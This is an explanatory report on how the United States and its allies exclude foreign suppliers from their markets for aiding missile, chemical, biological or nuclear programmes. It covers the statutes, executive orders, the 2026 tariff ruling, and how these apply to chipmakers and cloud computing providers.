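# Barring foreign suppliers from a market for aiding dangerous technology: authority, design, record, and reach over chip and cloud firms

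## What a market-exclusion penalty is

A market-exclusion penalty closes a government's own market to a foreign firm because of what the firm did elsewhere. The government may block the firm's products at the border (an import ban), forbid its own agencies to buy from the firm (a procurement ban), or cut the firm off from the country's banks. Suppose a firm in country B sells a missile part to country C. The government of country A thinks C's missiles are dangerous, but it has no jurisdiction over the sale because the seller is not its citizen and the part never entered its territory. B's law may well have allowed the sale, too. A cannot put the firm on trial, but it can stop buying from the firm and forbid its importers to buy from it.

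American law has provided for this case since 1990. *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (Rennack, 2007) recounts that Congress had mostly cut off foreign aid to countries engaged in nuclear proliferation before it enacted explicit guidelines for trade sanctions that year. Two years earlier, Congress had punished the Japanese toolmaker Toshiba Machine by a special law. The missile rule, *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* in the US Code, applies to a foreign person who knowingly trades in items on the list of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), when the items contribute to missiles in a country outside the regime. The MTCR is an understanding among supplier states about which missile goods to hold back. The item need not be American, as long as it "would be, if it were United States-origin", subject to American control.

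On 12 September 2024 the State Department used this rule against three Chinese companies, a Chinese citizen and a Pakistani company. For at least two years, the US government would not buy MTCR items from them, license such items to them, or allow any of their products into the country, according to the US Department of State's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions on Three PRC Entities, One PRC Individual* (2024). One of the companies was Xi'an Longde Technology Development. The United States had previously listed it for supplying a filament winding machine for Pakistan's long-range missile programme, according to Madhyamam's *US sanctions Chinese and Belarusian firms for supplying missile technology to Pakistan*. Such a machine can make rocket motor cases.

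### Four things it is not

Prosecutors must show that the accused broke a law that bound them. The missile penalty for foreigners has no such condition, whereas the one for Americans, in the US Code's *Denial of transfer of missile equipment or technology by United States persons* (2019), applies only if the trade was "in violation of" American export law. Prosecutors can reach foreigners too, but they need a link to the United States. The Department of Commerce, Department of the Treasury, and Department of Justice's *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* describes charges against three Latvians, a Ukrainian and two Baltic companies, two of whom pleaded guilty, over a precision grinding machine that they allegedly tried to smuggle from the United States to Russia. If the machine had come from a Latvian factory and the money from a Latvian bank, American prosecutors would probably have had nothing to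 charge, and the United States would have been left with exclusion. Congress seems to have thought of exclusion as a substitute for a trial that nobody else would hold, since the missile penalty lapses if a government that adheres to the MTCR takes enforcement action against the firm and the United States is satisfied with it.

Export denial stops goods, software or technology from going to the firm, while exclusion stops the firm's own goods from coming in. Governments often impose both in one act, which is why people confuse them, but they can also impose one without the other. In January 2026 the State Department listed six foreign persons under the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA), which penalises foreigners for weapons-related transfers to or from those three countries. The US Department of State's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons*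 (2026) contains a procurement ban and a refusal of export licences but no import ban. Under that measure alone, a private American customer may still buy from JS Research, the South Korean company on the list.

A tariff taxes goods but lets them in, and it usually applies to a product or a country rather than to one company for its conduct. *Sanctions Primer* (Collins-Chase, 2023) describes American import restrictions for foreign-policy purposes as bans or extra duties on categories of goods or on goods from particular countries. A ban on a single firm's output is narrower than either. The difference between a tariff and a ban has mattered legally since February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that the president may not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions orders.

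Exclusion applies to a named firm and leaves its neighbours alone, including competitors that can take over its orders, whereas an embargo cuts off a whole country regardless of what each of its firms has done. American practice has moved toward naming specific targets. Collins-Chase notes that sanctions since the late 1990s have more often aimed at individuals, companies and particular sectors. The Treasury's main list grew from 912 names at the end of 2000 to 9,421 in October 2021. That list also includes terrorists and drug traffickers, so its growth is evidence of a general shift toward listing specific targets, but little evidence of how often suppliers of weapons technology lose a market.

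### Two kinds of leverage

A market-exclusion penalty harms a firm only to the extent that the firm depends on the market. A toolmaker with American customers loses revenue as soon as an import ban begins, which can be called sales leverage. A firm may also need components, software, production equipment or dollars from the American market, which can be called supply leverage. Dollars are included because foreign banks commonly obtain them and pay them out through accounts at American banks. A firm can be exposed to only one kind of leverage. For example, a phone maker with no American customers may still be unable to build its phones without American chip technology.

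Some suppliers of weapons programmes are exposed to neither. The six persons listed in January 2026 included the foreign affairs bureau of North Korea's Second Academy of Natural Science, which is very unlikely to bid for a US federal contract. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) lists the target's dependence on the sanctioning country as one factor that may affect whether sanctions succeed.

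The penalty targets the supplier instead of the buyer because the supplier may have more trade to lose. Iran, for example, seeks abroad the missile goods that it cannot make at home, according to the US Department of Justice's *Iran Ballistic Missile Procurement Advisory* (2023). Iran has little American trade left, but a company in a third country that sells to Iran may have a good deal.

The instruments differ in which need they exploit.

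| Instrument | What the government stops | Sales leverage | Supply leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Entry of the firm's products | Yes | No |
| Procurement ban | Purchases by government agencies | Yes, for public buyers only | No |
| Entity List | Unlicensed shipments to the firm of items under US export rules | No | Yes: parts and technology |
| Blocking of assets | Dealings with the firm by US persons, and any use of its property in the United States | Yes | Yes: parts, technology and dollars |
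| Exclusion from correspondent banking | Accounts that US banks keep for a foreign bank | Indirectly | Yes: dollars |

The Entity List is, strictly speaking, a form of export denial, but it belongs in the table because a government that wants to hurt a firm will consider it alongside the others. Blocking is the most severe instrument because it works through both needs at once. In September 2024, on the same day that Xi'an Longde lost its right to sell into the United States, the State Department put a Chinese research institute under Executive Order 13382, which blocks the assets of weapons proliferators. Miller (2024), in *United States Continues to Impose Sanctions on Suppliers*, said that the institute had worked with the Pakistani body behind the missile programme. Correspondent banking restrictions normally target a bank directly. A correspondent account is one that a bank keeps for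 another bank to make payments on its behalf, and a manufacturer is affected when its own bank can no longer settle in dollars.

Sales leverage is simpler to apply because the government controls its own ports and purchasing offices. Supply leverage depends on every supplier holding back, and each one that does leaves more business for any that does not. After the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, including sales of certain goods made abroad with American technology, two of the three main makers of hard disk drives stopped selling to it. The third, Seagate, continued and became Huawei's only source of the drives. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, the largest of its kind that the Commerce Department had imposed, according to the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice.

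### In what sense the penalty is extraterritorial

Foreign governments often call such measures extraterritorial. The term is accurate insofar as American officials judge a sale between a Chinese company and a Pakistani one by a standard that applies even if neither country has accepted it. But the officials act on that judgment at home, by giving orders to customs officers, contracting officers and banks, all of whom American law already binds. The firm can still sell missile parts if it is willing to accept exclusion from the American market.

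Export rules go further than an import ban because they impose legal duties on foreigners abroad, which an import ban does not. American officials hold that "the law follows the goods", so that a distributor in the United Arab Emirates who forwards an American item to Iran without permission has broken US law and can be penalized.

Secondary sanctions are similar to market exclusion, and much of the dispute is about them. A secondary sanction penalizes a foreign firm for dealing with a sanctioned target, even though the deal had no link to the sanctioning state. It depends on who the customer was, whereas the missile rule depends mainly on what the firm sold and what the goods were for. Collins-Chase writes that secondary sanctions force firms to choose between the target and the American financial system, and that US partners and allies sometimes see them as an attempt to enforce American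 law abroad. The supplier's own government may also object to market exclusion itself. After the September 2024 listings, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington said China firmly opposes unilateral sanctions, according to Nukta's *US imposes sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile program*.

The complaint is stronger against some instruments than others. A procurement ban is little more than a customer's decision to buy elsewhere. An import ban overrides private buyers in A who wanted the goods, though those buyers live under A's laws. Blocking, or the loss of dollar payments, can disrupt a firm's trade with countries that have no dispute with it, because a payment from Brazil to Malaysia may pass through a bank in New York. In that case, the act still takes place at home, but most of its effect is abroad.

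### Dual-use goods, licences and three departments

Most of the goods in these cases are dual-use goods rather than weapons. US law defines dual-use goods as commodities, software or technologies that have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist, law-enforcement or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. Factories use filament winding machines, for example, which wrap fibre around a form, to make pipes and gas tanks. The earlier listing of Xi'an Longde also named another Chinese company, for supplying welding equipment and a linear accelerator used to inspect solid rocket motors. A seller of any of these can say, sometimes truthfully, that it thought the buyer was an ordinary manufacturer.

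Governments control exports of dangerous technology by requiring a licence, which is official permission to send a controlled item abroad. Before granting one, officials consider the item, the destination, the recipient and the likely use. Supplier states agree on common lists of what to control through four groups: the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology. The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA) covers goods on these lists and those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as goods just below the listed specifications if officials determine that they could make a material contribution to a weapon.

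Three American departments administer most of these penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods and keeps the Entity List. Nobody may send items covered by US export rules to a party on that list without a licence. The Treasury controls access to dollars, American banks and property in the United States. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and companies whose assets it has blocked. The State Department decides who has made a forbidden weapons-related transfer and publishes the result. Other departments have supporting roles. Justice prosecutes, Homeland Security runs the customs service, and Defense keeps a list of Chinese military companies.

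More than one office is involved in shutting a firm out of a market. In its September 2024 notice, the State Department referred questions about the procurement ban to one of its own officials and questions about the import ban to the Treasury. A firm can be on one list but not another, so a reader who knows only that a firm is "sanctioned" knows very little about what it can still sell, buy or pay for.

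### From missile parts to computing power

Officials now discuss advanced chips in much the same terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and described them in a release on the controls as "critical for military advantage". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim more broadly, as limiting the computing power Chinese companies have to develop frontier AI models for both military and civilian purposes. The controls also depend on a category from the arms trade, Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains the link by noting that advanced AI chips could help military services.

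Rented computing power came next. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that will go to data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. The pattern resembles the missile case, in that a supplier in a third country provides an input to a customer that has trouble making it and that the United States wants to deny. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions import restrictions as a possible response to evasion, but against countries that tolerate it. For the foreign firms involved, it mentions the Entity List and temporary export prohibitions,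 which are forms of export denial.

The comparison is weak in several places. Civilian use of computing power is enormous, which BIS partly acknowledges by exempting commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products and posts to show users of shops and social media. Winding machines also have civilian uses, but an inspector can examine what they produce. A data centre operator can move the same chips from one job to another within minutes without changing anything about the building.

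There is also no treaty that forbids selling chips or renting out servers. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapon outright, and the MTCR, though only an understanding, gives country A a list that many other suppliers share. The limit on computing power is an American figure that BIS can revise. Until recently, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised that providing computing capacity lay outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

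The penalty is also harder to use when there are few suppliers. Hardly any American buyer will notice if the United States bars a trading company in Xi'an, but only a handful of firms in the world make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and American industry is among their largest customers. The missile statute lets the president waive the penalty for a product that is essential to national security and comes from a sole supplier. This clause would seldom matter for a dealer in winding machines, but a leading chipmaker's lawyers would invoke it immediately.

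## Finding the legal authority to exclude a foreign firm

No American law lets officials bar a foreign firm simply because it helped someone build dangerous technology. Officials rely instead on statutes and executive orders that Congress and successive presidents wrote at different times for different weapons. Each has its own trigger, the conduct that must or may lead to a penalty, and the penalties also differ. A firm that knowingly supplies a germ-weapons programme could lose access to the whole American market, while one that helps with an atomic bomb loses only its federal contracts, at least under the statute written for that case.

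### The weapons statutes

In 1990, Congress added the missile penalty to section 73 of the Arms Export Control Act, which governs arms sales, and section 11B of the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, which used to govern dual-use exports. The two laws have nearly the same trigger, which is knowingly trading in items on the MTCR list. The severity of the penalty depends on what the firm sold. Category I of the list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Category II covers mostly smaller parts, materials and production equipment.

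Under section 11B, a firm that makes a Category II sale is denied American licences for missile technology for two years. For a Category I sale, the denial lasts at least two years and covers everything the act controls. Under section 73, the firm also loses government contracts. The import ban requires a further finding that the trade "substantially contributed" to the missiles, and once the president has made that finding he must impose the ban. The ban on Xi'an Longde and the others in September 2024 therefore implies that officials had made this finding about them.

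Firms in allied countries have a good defence against the missile penalty. It does not apply to a sale to a user in an MTCR adherent country, or to a sale authorised under an adherent's law, unless the seller got the authorisation by fraud. Adherents are the regime's members and any country that follows its rules under an understanding with the United States. A Japanese or Dutch company with a valid export licence is therefore safe from this penalty. Rennack describes a partial exception, section 73B, which lets the president act anyway if the company's government has reached an understanding with the United States since 2000 that preserves the right to do so.

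The president has less choice under section 4613 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Chemical and biological weapons proliferation sanctions*. He must impose both an import ban and a procurement ban on a foreign person who "knowingly and materially contributed", through exports, to an effort to acquire such weapons. The goods count even if they are not on a control list, provided they would have been subject to American jurisdiction had they been American goods. A licence from the seller's own government is no defence.

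The chemical and biological trigger applies only when the recipient is a country that has used these weapons unlawfully or against its own people since 1980 or has made substantial preparations to do so, a state that supports terrorism, or some other "country, project, or entity" that the president has designated. Because "project" is on that list, the president can designate a single laboratory without designating its country. A parallel section, the U.S. Code's *Sanctions against certain foreign persons* (22 USC 2798), adds "any other transaction" to the list of ways to contribute, so it could cover a bank or an engineering consultancy that shipped nothing.

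The nuclear statute, the U.S. Code's *Imposition of procurement sanction on persons engaging in export activities* (22 USC 6301), bars firms only from the federal market. It covers exports that help a person, a group or a "non-nuclear-weapon state" acquire a nuclear explosive, or acquire plutonium or enriched uranium outside international safeguards. It does not cover help for the arsenals of China or Russia, because they are nuclear-weapon states. American companies can also lose federal contracts under it, which is unusual among these laws. Congress's heavier nuclear penalties apply to governments. Rennack lists provisions that end aid to states that trade in enrichment or reprocessing technology without safeguards, and others that also end arms sales and credit when a state without nuclear weapons tests one.

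*Measures against persons involved in activities that violate arms control treaties* (22 USC 2593e), a 2016 provision of the U.S. Code, bars federal agencies from signing or renewing contracts with people and companies that the Treasury has listed for helping a country break arms-control commitments. Each year the executive branch reports its findings on which countries are breaking arms-control commitments that they share with the United States. Within 30 days, the Treasury must send Congress a list of the people and companies from those countries whose activities contributed to the findings, and of anyone, from any country, who gave them material support for the breach. The Treasury needs only "credible information" to name someone. The provision does not apply to a country if the Director of National Intelligence determines that it is cooperating closely with American intelligence.

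All four penalties are formally mandatory, but three apply only after the president determines that a particular firm engaged in the prohibited conduct, and he has no deadline for deciding. The Congressional Research Service observes that statutory sanctions typically leave the president substantial discretion over who meets the criteria. The arms-control provision is stricter because the Treasury's duty to report begins with a document that the government must already publish every year.

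### The discretionary powers

Congress and the president have also created discretionary powers. The Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act (INKSNA) requires the president to report periodically to Congress on every foreign person credibly linked to a weapons-related transfer to or from one of the three countries. He may then impose some, all or none of the act's measures, but must explain why if he imposes none. The measures do not include an import ban.

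President Clinton issued Executive Order 12938 in November 1994, when he declared an emergency under IEEPA over the spread of weapons of mass destruction. As amended, it allows the Secretary of State to find that a foreign person has materially contributed, or tried to contribute, to a weapons or missile programme "of proliferation concern". The firm can then lose its federal contracts, and the Treasury can bar imports of its goods, technology and services. The order is easier to use than the missile statute because it has no list of items and no exemption for sales that an MTCR adherent has licensed, and it does not require officials to show that the firm knew what it was contributing to.

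Executive Order 13382, which President Bush signed in June 2005, goes further and blocks the assets of foreign persons whose activities have materially contributed to the spread of these weapons or "pose a risk of materially contributing" to it. It also covers those who support someone already listed.

| Authority | Trigger | Must or may | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile transfers: Arms Export Control Act, section 73, and 50 USC 4612 | Knowingly trading in MTCR items that contribute to missiles in a non-adherent country | Must | Export licences; federal contracts (section 73 only); imports, after a finding of substantial contribution |
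| Chemical and biological weapons: 22 USC 2798 and 50 USC 4613 | Knowingly and materially contributing to certain countries' or designated programmes | Must | Federal contracts and imports |
| Nuclear transfers: 22 USC 6301 | Knowingly and materially helping a person, group or non-nuclear-weapon state toward a bomb or unsafeguarded material | Must | Federal contracts |
| Arms-control violations: 22 USC 2593e | Contributing to a country's breach, or materially supporting those who did | Must | Federal contracts |
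| INKSNA | Weapons-related transfers to or from Iran, North Korea or Syria | May | Federal contracts and export licences |
| Executive Order 12938 | Materially contributing to a weapons programme of proliferation concern | May, in effect | Federal contracts and imports |
| Executive Order 13382 | Contributing, or posing a risk of contributing, to the spread of weapons of mass destruction | May | All dealings with Americans |
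| CoCom violations: 50 USC 4611 | Breaking a national export rule based on CoCom | Must if the Soviet bloc gained substantially; otherwise may | Federal contracts and imports |

### The law against breaking CoCom rules

A supplier facing most of these penalties can object that it broke no rule that applied to it. That objection doesn't apply to section 4611 of title 50, in the last row, the one general law that bars foreign firms for breaking their own country's multilateral export controls. Congress passed it in August 1988, alongside the special penalty for Toshiba Machine. The controls came from the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, through which Western states and Japan agreed until 1994 on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each member wrote the agreed controls into its own regulations, and the others had little recourse if it enforced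 them weakly.

The section remains in the U.S. Code, under *War and National Defense*. It applies if the president determines that a firm violated a regulation that a country had issued under the CoCom agreement, and that the violation led to a "substantial enhancement of Soviet and East bloc capabilities" in fields such as submarine warfare, missiles or strategic aircraft. He must then ban federal purchases from the firm and all imports of its products for two to five years. He can add "other critical technologies" to the list of fields on the advice of the National Security Council, if the damage to the strategic balance was serious. The Attorney General can also sue the firm for the cost of restoring U.S. military preparedness.

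Congress kept this section and two others when it repealed the rest of the Export Administration Act in August 2018. The section is still valid law, but it applies to almost nothing, because CoCom ended more than thirty years ago and there is no longer an East bloc whose capabilities a sale could enhance. It also requires the president to describe its sanctions in an annual report that the 2018 repeal abolished.

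The text refers to "the group known as the Coordinating Committee" and makes no provision for a successor, so a lawyer would have only a weak argument that today's regimes, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, count as CoCom's successors.

Congress could revive the section with a small amendment. Subsection (h) already lets the president impose the same two bans at his discretion, for up to five years, without a finding about the Soviet bloc. Only its reference to CoCom makes it unusable. If Congress replaced that reference with the four current supplier regimes, the president could use the power against, for example, a German firm that had evaded Germany's rules on listed machine tools. To revive the mandatory version, Congress would also have to replace the reference to the Soviet bloc with a current set of adversaries. An obvious candidate would be Country Group D:5, the category of arms-embargoed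 countries that the chip controls use.

This amendment would still not cover much of the present dispute over chips. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their controls on advanced chipmaking tools in 2023 as national measures outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes Russia. A useful amendment would have to cover export rules that a partner country keeps in parallel with the United States, whether or not those rules are part of a formal regime. It would also have to say who decides which countries are partners.

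Even with the broadest wording, the section would apply only when a firm broke its own government's law. If the Dutch government licenses a sale, the section cannot be used against the seller. It would also rarely cover rented computing power, since few governments have an export rule that a cloud provider could break by letting a foreign customer log in. But this reliance on the other government's law is also the section's main attraction, because that government can hardly object when Washington punishes a firm for breaking it.

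The 1988 act also amended section 1864 of title 19, which allows the president to restrict imports from a person who violates a regulation issued under a multilateral export-control agreement, formal or informal, to which the United States is a party. The section does not name CoCom. Before the president can act, negotiations with the responsible government must fail, and then a majority of the other parties must agree to the restriction or at least not oppose it. A president who could meet those conditions would have less need of a unilateral penalty, which may explain why the provision gets so little attention.

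### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

IEEPA gives the president the most freedom because he defines what triggers action. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then act against property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it by joint resolution.

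On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The case concerned two sets of tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the act, one over illegal drugs and one over trade deficits. The justices' reasoning also bears on import bans. IEEPA lists nine verbs for what the president may do, including "regulate", "nullify" and "prevent or prohibit" importation. The government argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts replied for the majority that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree" from the other powers listed, since they raise revenue from American importers. He added that if "regulate" included taxing, the act would also authorise taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

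This reasoning still permits import bans. The opinion gives "blocking imports" as an example of what the nine verbs allow, and cites the 2001 order that blocked diamonds from the insurgent regime in Sierra Leone. The dissenters did not dispute the power to prohibit imports either, since their case for tariffs partly relied on it. The legal basis for Executive Order 12938, which includes an import ban, and Executive Order 13382 is therefore unchanged.

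A firm could still challenge a ban in court. The Court declined to set out the limits of the power to "regulate ... importation". Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), requires clear authority from Congress for executive action of extraordinary economic or political significance. A company whose chips are in most American data centres might argue that banning them is such an action. It would have a harder case than the importers who challenged the tariffs, because the statute contains the word "prohibit" and presidents have relied on it for decades. A narrower argument concerns ownership. The power extends to property in which a foreigner has "any interest". That plainly covers goods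 the maker still owns when they reach the port, but it is less clear that it covers goods an American importer bought and paid for abroad.

After the ruling, the president can no longer use IEEPA to punish a supplier with an extra duty that keeps its goods available at a higher price. He can still prohibit the goods and grant licences for particular shipments. A substantial fee for each licence would probably meet the same objection as a tariff.

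Congress can still grant a tariff power explicitly, and it soon did. On 18 September 2026 President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which allows tariffs on the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas, according to CBS News' *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham* (2026). The Senate's version capped the tariffs at 100 percent and also covered the five countries that do most to help Russia evade sanctions, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *Cosponsor the Bipartisan Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026). Because these tariffs apply to countries, a firm that sold Russia nothing would pay them just as a firm that supplied Russia would.

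### Closing a market without a weapons trigger

Other American laws can close markets to foreign products whether or not anyone built a weapon. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department finds that the imports threaten national security. Presidents have used it to impose tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that it permits licence fees. The Court left that decision in place in the 2026 case because section 232 mentions duties and lets the president act "as he deems necessary".

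Section 232 is poorly suited to excluding a supplier for its conduct abroad. The statute has Commerce investigate how imports of a product affect U.S. national security, and a maker's sales to a third country fall outside that question. Officials might find that dependence on foreign chips is dangerous, but the remedy would naturally apply to every maker's chips, including those of makers that had refused to sell to China. A proclamation that singled out one company's chips over its sales to China would invite the objection that the security finding was a pretext.

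The supply-chain rules for information and communications technology fit this purpose better, because officials can apply them to a single company. Under these rules, which are based on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology that poses an undue risk and comes from persons owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. In June 2024 it used the rules to stop Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling its products in the United States. The rules would ordinarily not cover a Taiwanese chipmaker or a cloud company in the Gulf unless an adversary owned or controlled it.

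A 2018 procurement law authorizes supply-chain exclusion orders, which have no such limit on nationality. A council of agencies can recommend that the government stop buying certain technology from a named source, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can then order it for the agencies under them. The order closes only the federal market, and its purpose is to keep out products that someone could use to spy on or sabotage government systems. If a Dutch company's machine works properly and sends no data to outsiders, the company's sale of another one to China does not make it a supply-chain risk.

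Congress can also name the firms in the law without setting a trigger. It did so in section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023. From December 2027, that section will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese makers: Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, Yangtze Memory Technologies and ChangXin Memory Technologies. Officials have nothing to prove under such a law, but a named firm that changes its conduct can regain the market only by persuading Congress to pass another law.

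### The European Union, Britain and Japan

The European Union has no general law that excludes a firm for supplying dangerous technology. It adopts sanctions regimes for particular countries or problems, then lists names under them. All member governments must agree to each regime. The regime against Russia has gone furthest in listing companies from third countries.

The milder listing is in an annex to Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main law on trade with Russia. European exporters may not send dual-use goods or certain advanced technology to companies in the annex, which include firms in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. These companies can still sell to Europe. The stricter listing, under Regulation 269/2014, freezes a company's assets and forbids anyone in the EU to make funds or other economic resources available to it. This effectively stops European customers from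 buying from the company because they cannot lawfully pay it, although the regulation contains no import ban. In December 2024 the EU put Chinese companies under this full set of measures for the first time, for supplying drone parts and microelectronics to Russia's military industry.

Outside the Russian case, the nearest European equivalent to the American weapons statutes is a 2018 sanctions regime on chemical weapons. It allows the EU to freeze the assets of people and companies anywhere that help to make, acquire or use such weapons. The EU also has regimes that target the nuclear and missile programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of these would cover a company that supplied another country's missile programme, so the member governments would first have to agree on a new regime.

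British ministers can move faster, since they need no other government's consent. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, they make regulations for each regime and then designate people and companies. The Russia regulations cover anyone, anywhere, who provides goods or technology that could contribute to destabilising Ukraine. Designation freezes assets much as it does in the EU. Separately, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets a minister put a supplier on a debarment list because it threatens national security. That standard concerns risk to Britain, but it is loose enough that a minister might apply it to a firm that arms an adversary.

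Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows the government to require approval for payments, exports and imports, and refusing approval has the effect of a freeze or a ban. The government can require approval to carry out a treaty, to contribute to international efforts for peace, or after the Cabinet decides that Japan's own peace and security require it. In June 2024, Japan used the act to ban exports to companies in China and several other countries over the companies' dealings with Russia. The act could support an import ban on a single foreign firm, but Japan has mainly used its import powers against countries and types of goods.

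### Chips and computing services

None of the American weapons laws makes supplying advanced chips or computing power an offence in itself. They apply to a chipmaker or cloud provider only because of who its customer is or what that customer is doing.

The chemical and biological statutes are the easiest to apply because they have no control list. If a foreign company knowingly made a material contribution to a designated germ-weapons project by supplying servers, the government would have to end its federal contracts and block imports of its products. A company that rented out the servers remotely might argue that it had exported no goods, but the phrase "any other transaction" in 22 USC 2798 would probably cover the rental. The two executive orders could apply for similar reasons, and could also extend to nuclear weapons and missiles. The missile statute is less useful because the MTCR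 list includes some ruggedised and radiation-hardened computers but no ordinary data-centre chips. INKSNA includes powerful computers through the Wassenaar list, but China is not one of the three countries it covers.

Other laws apply because of who the customer is, whatever the product, so they cover chips as well as gearboxes. Under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* (22 USC 9525), the president must impose at least five sanctions from a menu on anyone who knowingly engages in a significant transaction with Russia's defence or intelligence sector. The menu includes a procurement ban and several banking restrictions. The Graham Act's sponsors wanted a firmer rule. A summary from Senator Blumenthal's office, *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), describes mandatory sanctions on foreign companies that support Russia's defence industrial base, and FDD Action found the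 same provision in the version that passed the Senate in August.

The U.S. *Fight and Combat Rampant Iranian Missile Exports Act* requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly provide Iranian state entities with parts that "may contribute" to missile technology. A dealer in guidance chips could easily meet this low threshold.

One order mentions semiconductors, but only indirectly. In December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from correspondent accounts if they handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury's list of sensitive goods under that order includes materials for making semiconductors.

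The triggers described above leave a gap when the customer is Chinese. If a company in Singapore rents computing power to a Chinese AI developer that has no known part in a weapons programme, none of them would lead to an import or procurement ban. If the company broke the new BIS rule on chips in such data centres, it could face fines and lose access to American exports, but the export-control statute behind the rule contains no import ban. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List for acting contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, a test broad enough for almost any case, but that too restricts only what the company can buy.

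To block a foreign firm's products, a president would have to issue a new order under IEEPA. President Biden set a precedent for the emergency in August 2023, when he declared one over the progress of China and other countries of concern in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. He used it to restrict American investment there. After the 2026 ruling, a new order could prohibit a supplier's products but could not put a tariff on them.

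## Deciding whom to list and proving the case

Once a law or an order permits exclusion, officials have to find the suppliers, work out what each one did and decide which to name. Most of this happens in private. The fullest public account is *Nonproliferation* (2015), a report on INKSNA by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It describes twelve steps, from the first intelligence reports to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

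### From an intelligence report to a published name

Suppose American intelligence learns that a company in country B has shipped a filament winding machine to Iran. Four working groups led by the State Department meet regularly to review such reports. The groups cover missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, and technology transfers. They flag sales that might lead to a penalty and look for shipments that the United States could still stop on the way.

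Officials then compare the machine with the control lists. If it meets a listed specification, they can count the sale at once; otherwise they have to decide whether it could make a material contribution to a weapon. State gathers the year's sales into one file and adds a history of its diplomacy over each sale. It sends the file to the intelligence agencies, which check the facts and decide whether State may publish each company's name. Some suppliers presumably escape listing because naming them would expose a source.

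Under the missile, chemical and biological, and nuclear statutes, officials must find that a firm acted knowingly before any penalty applies. INKSNA instead requires the president to report a firm to Congress on credible information that the transfer took place, even if the firm did not act knowingly. He must exempt the firm from the penalty if he finds that it did not act knowingly, that the goods made no material contribution, that the sale followed the guidelines of a supplier regime to which the firm's government adheres, or that that government has already imposed meaningful penalties.

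Officials may also consult the firm's government. Under the chemical, biological and nuclear statutes, the president can delay the penalty for up to 90 days while he does so, and he can extend the delay if that government is acting against the firm. INKSNA encourages State to contact the government so that it can explain the sale or clear the company. Early contact risks the government warning the firm, but it can also end the trade without a listing. State officials told GAO that the threat of a penalty sometimes leads governments to halt a transfer or punish the company themselves.

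Officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies then discuss each transfer and advise on whether to report it and whether to penalise the firm. State's own bureaus review the results, and the Deputy Secretary of State makes the final decision. State may impose the penalty only after it has named the firm in a report to Congress. It publishes its notice last, and in January 2026 it did so five days after the measures took effect on the 22nd.

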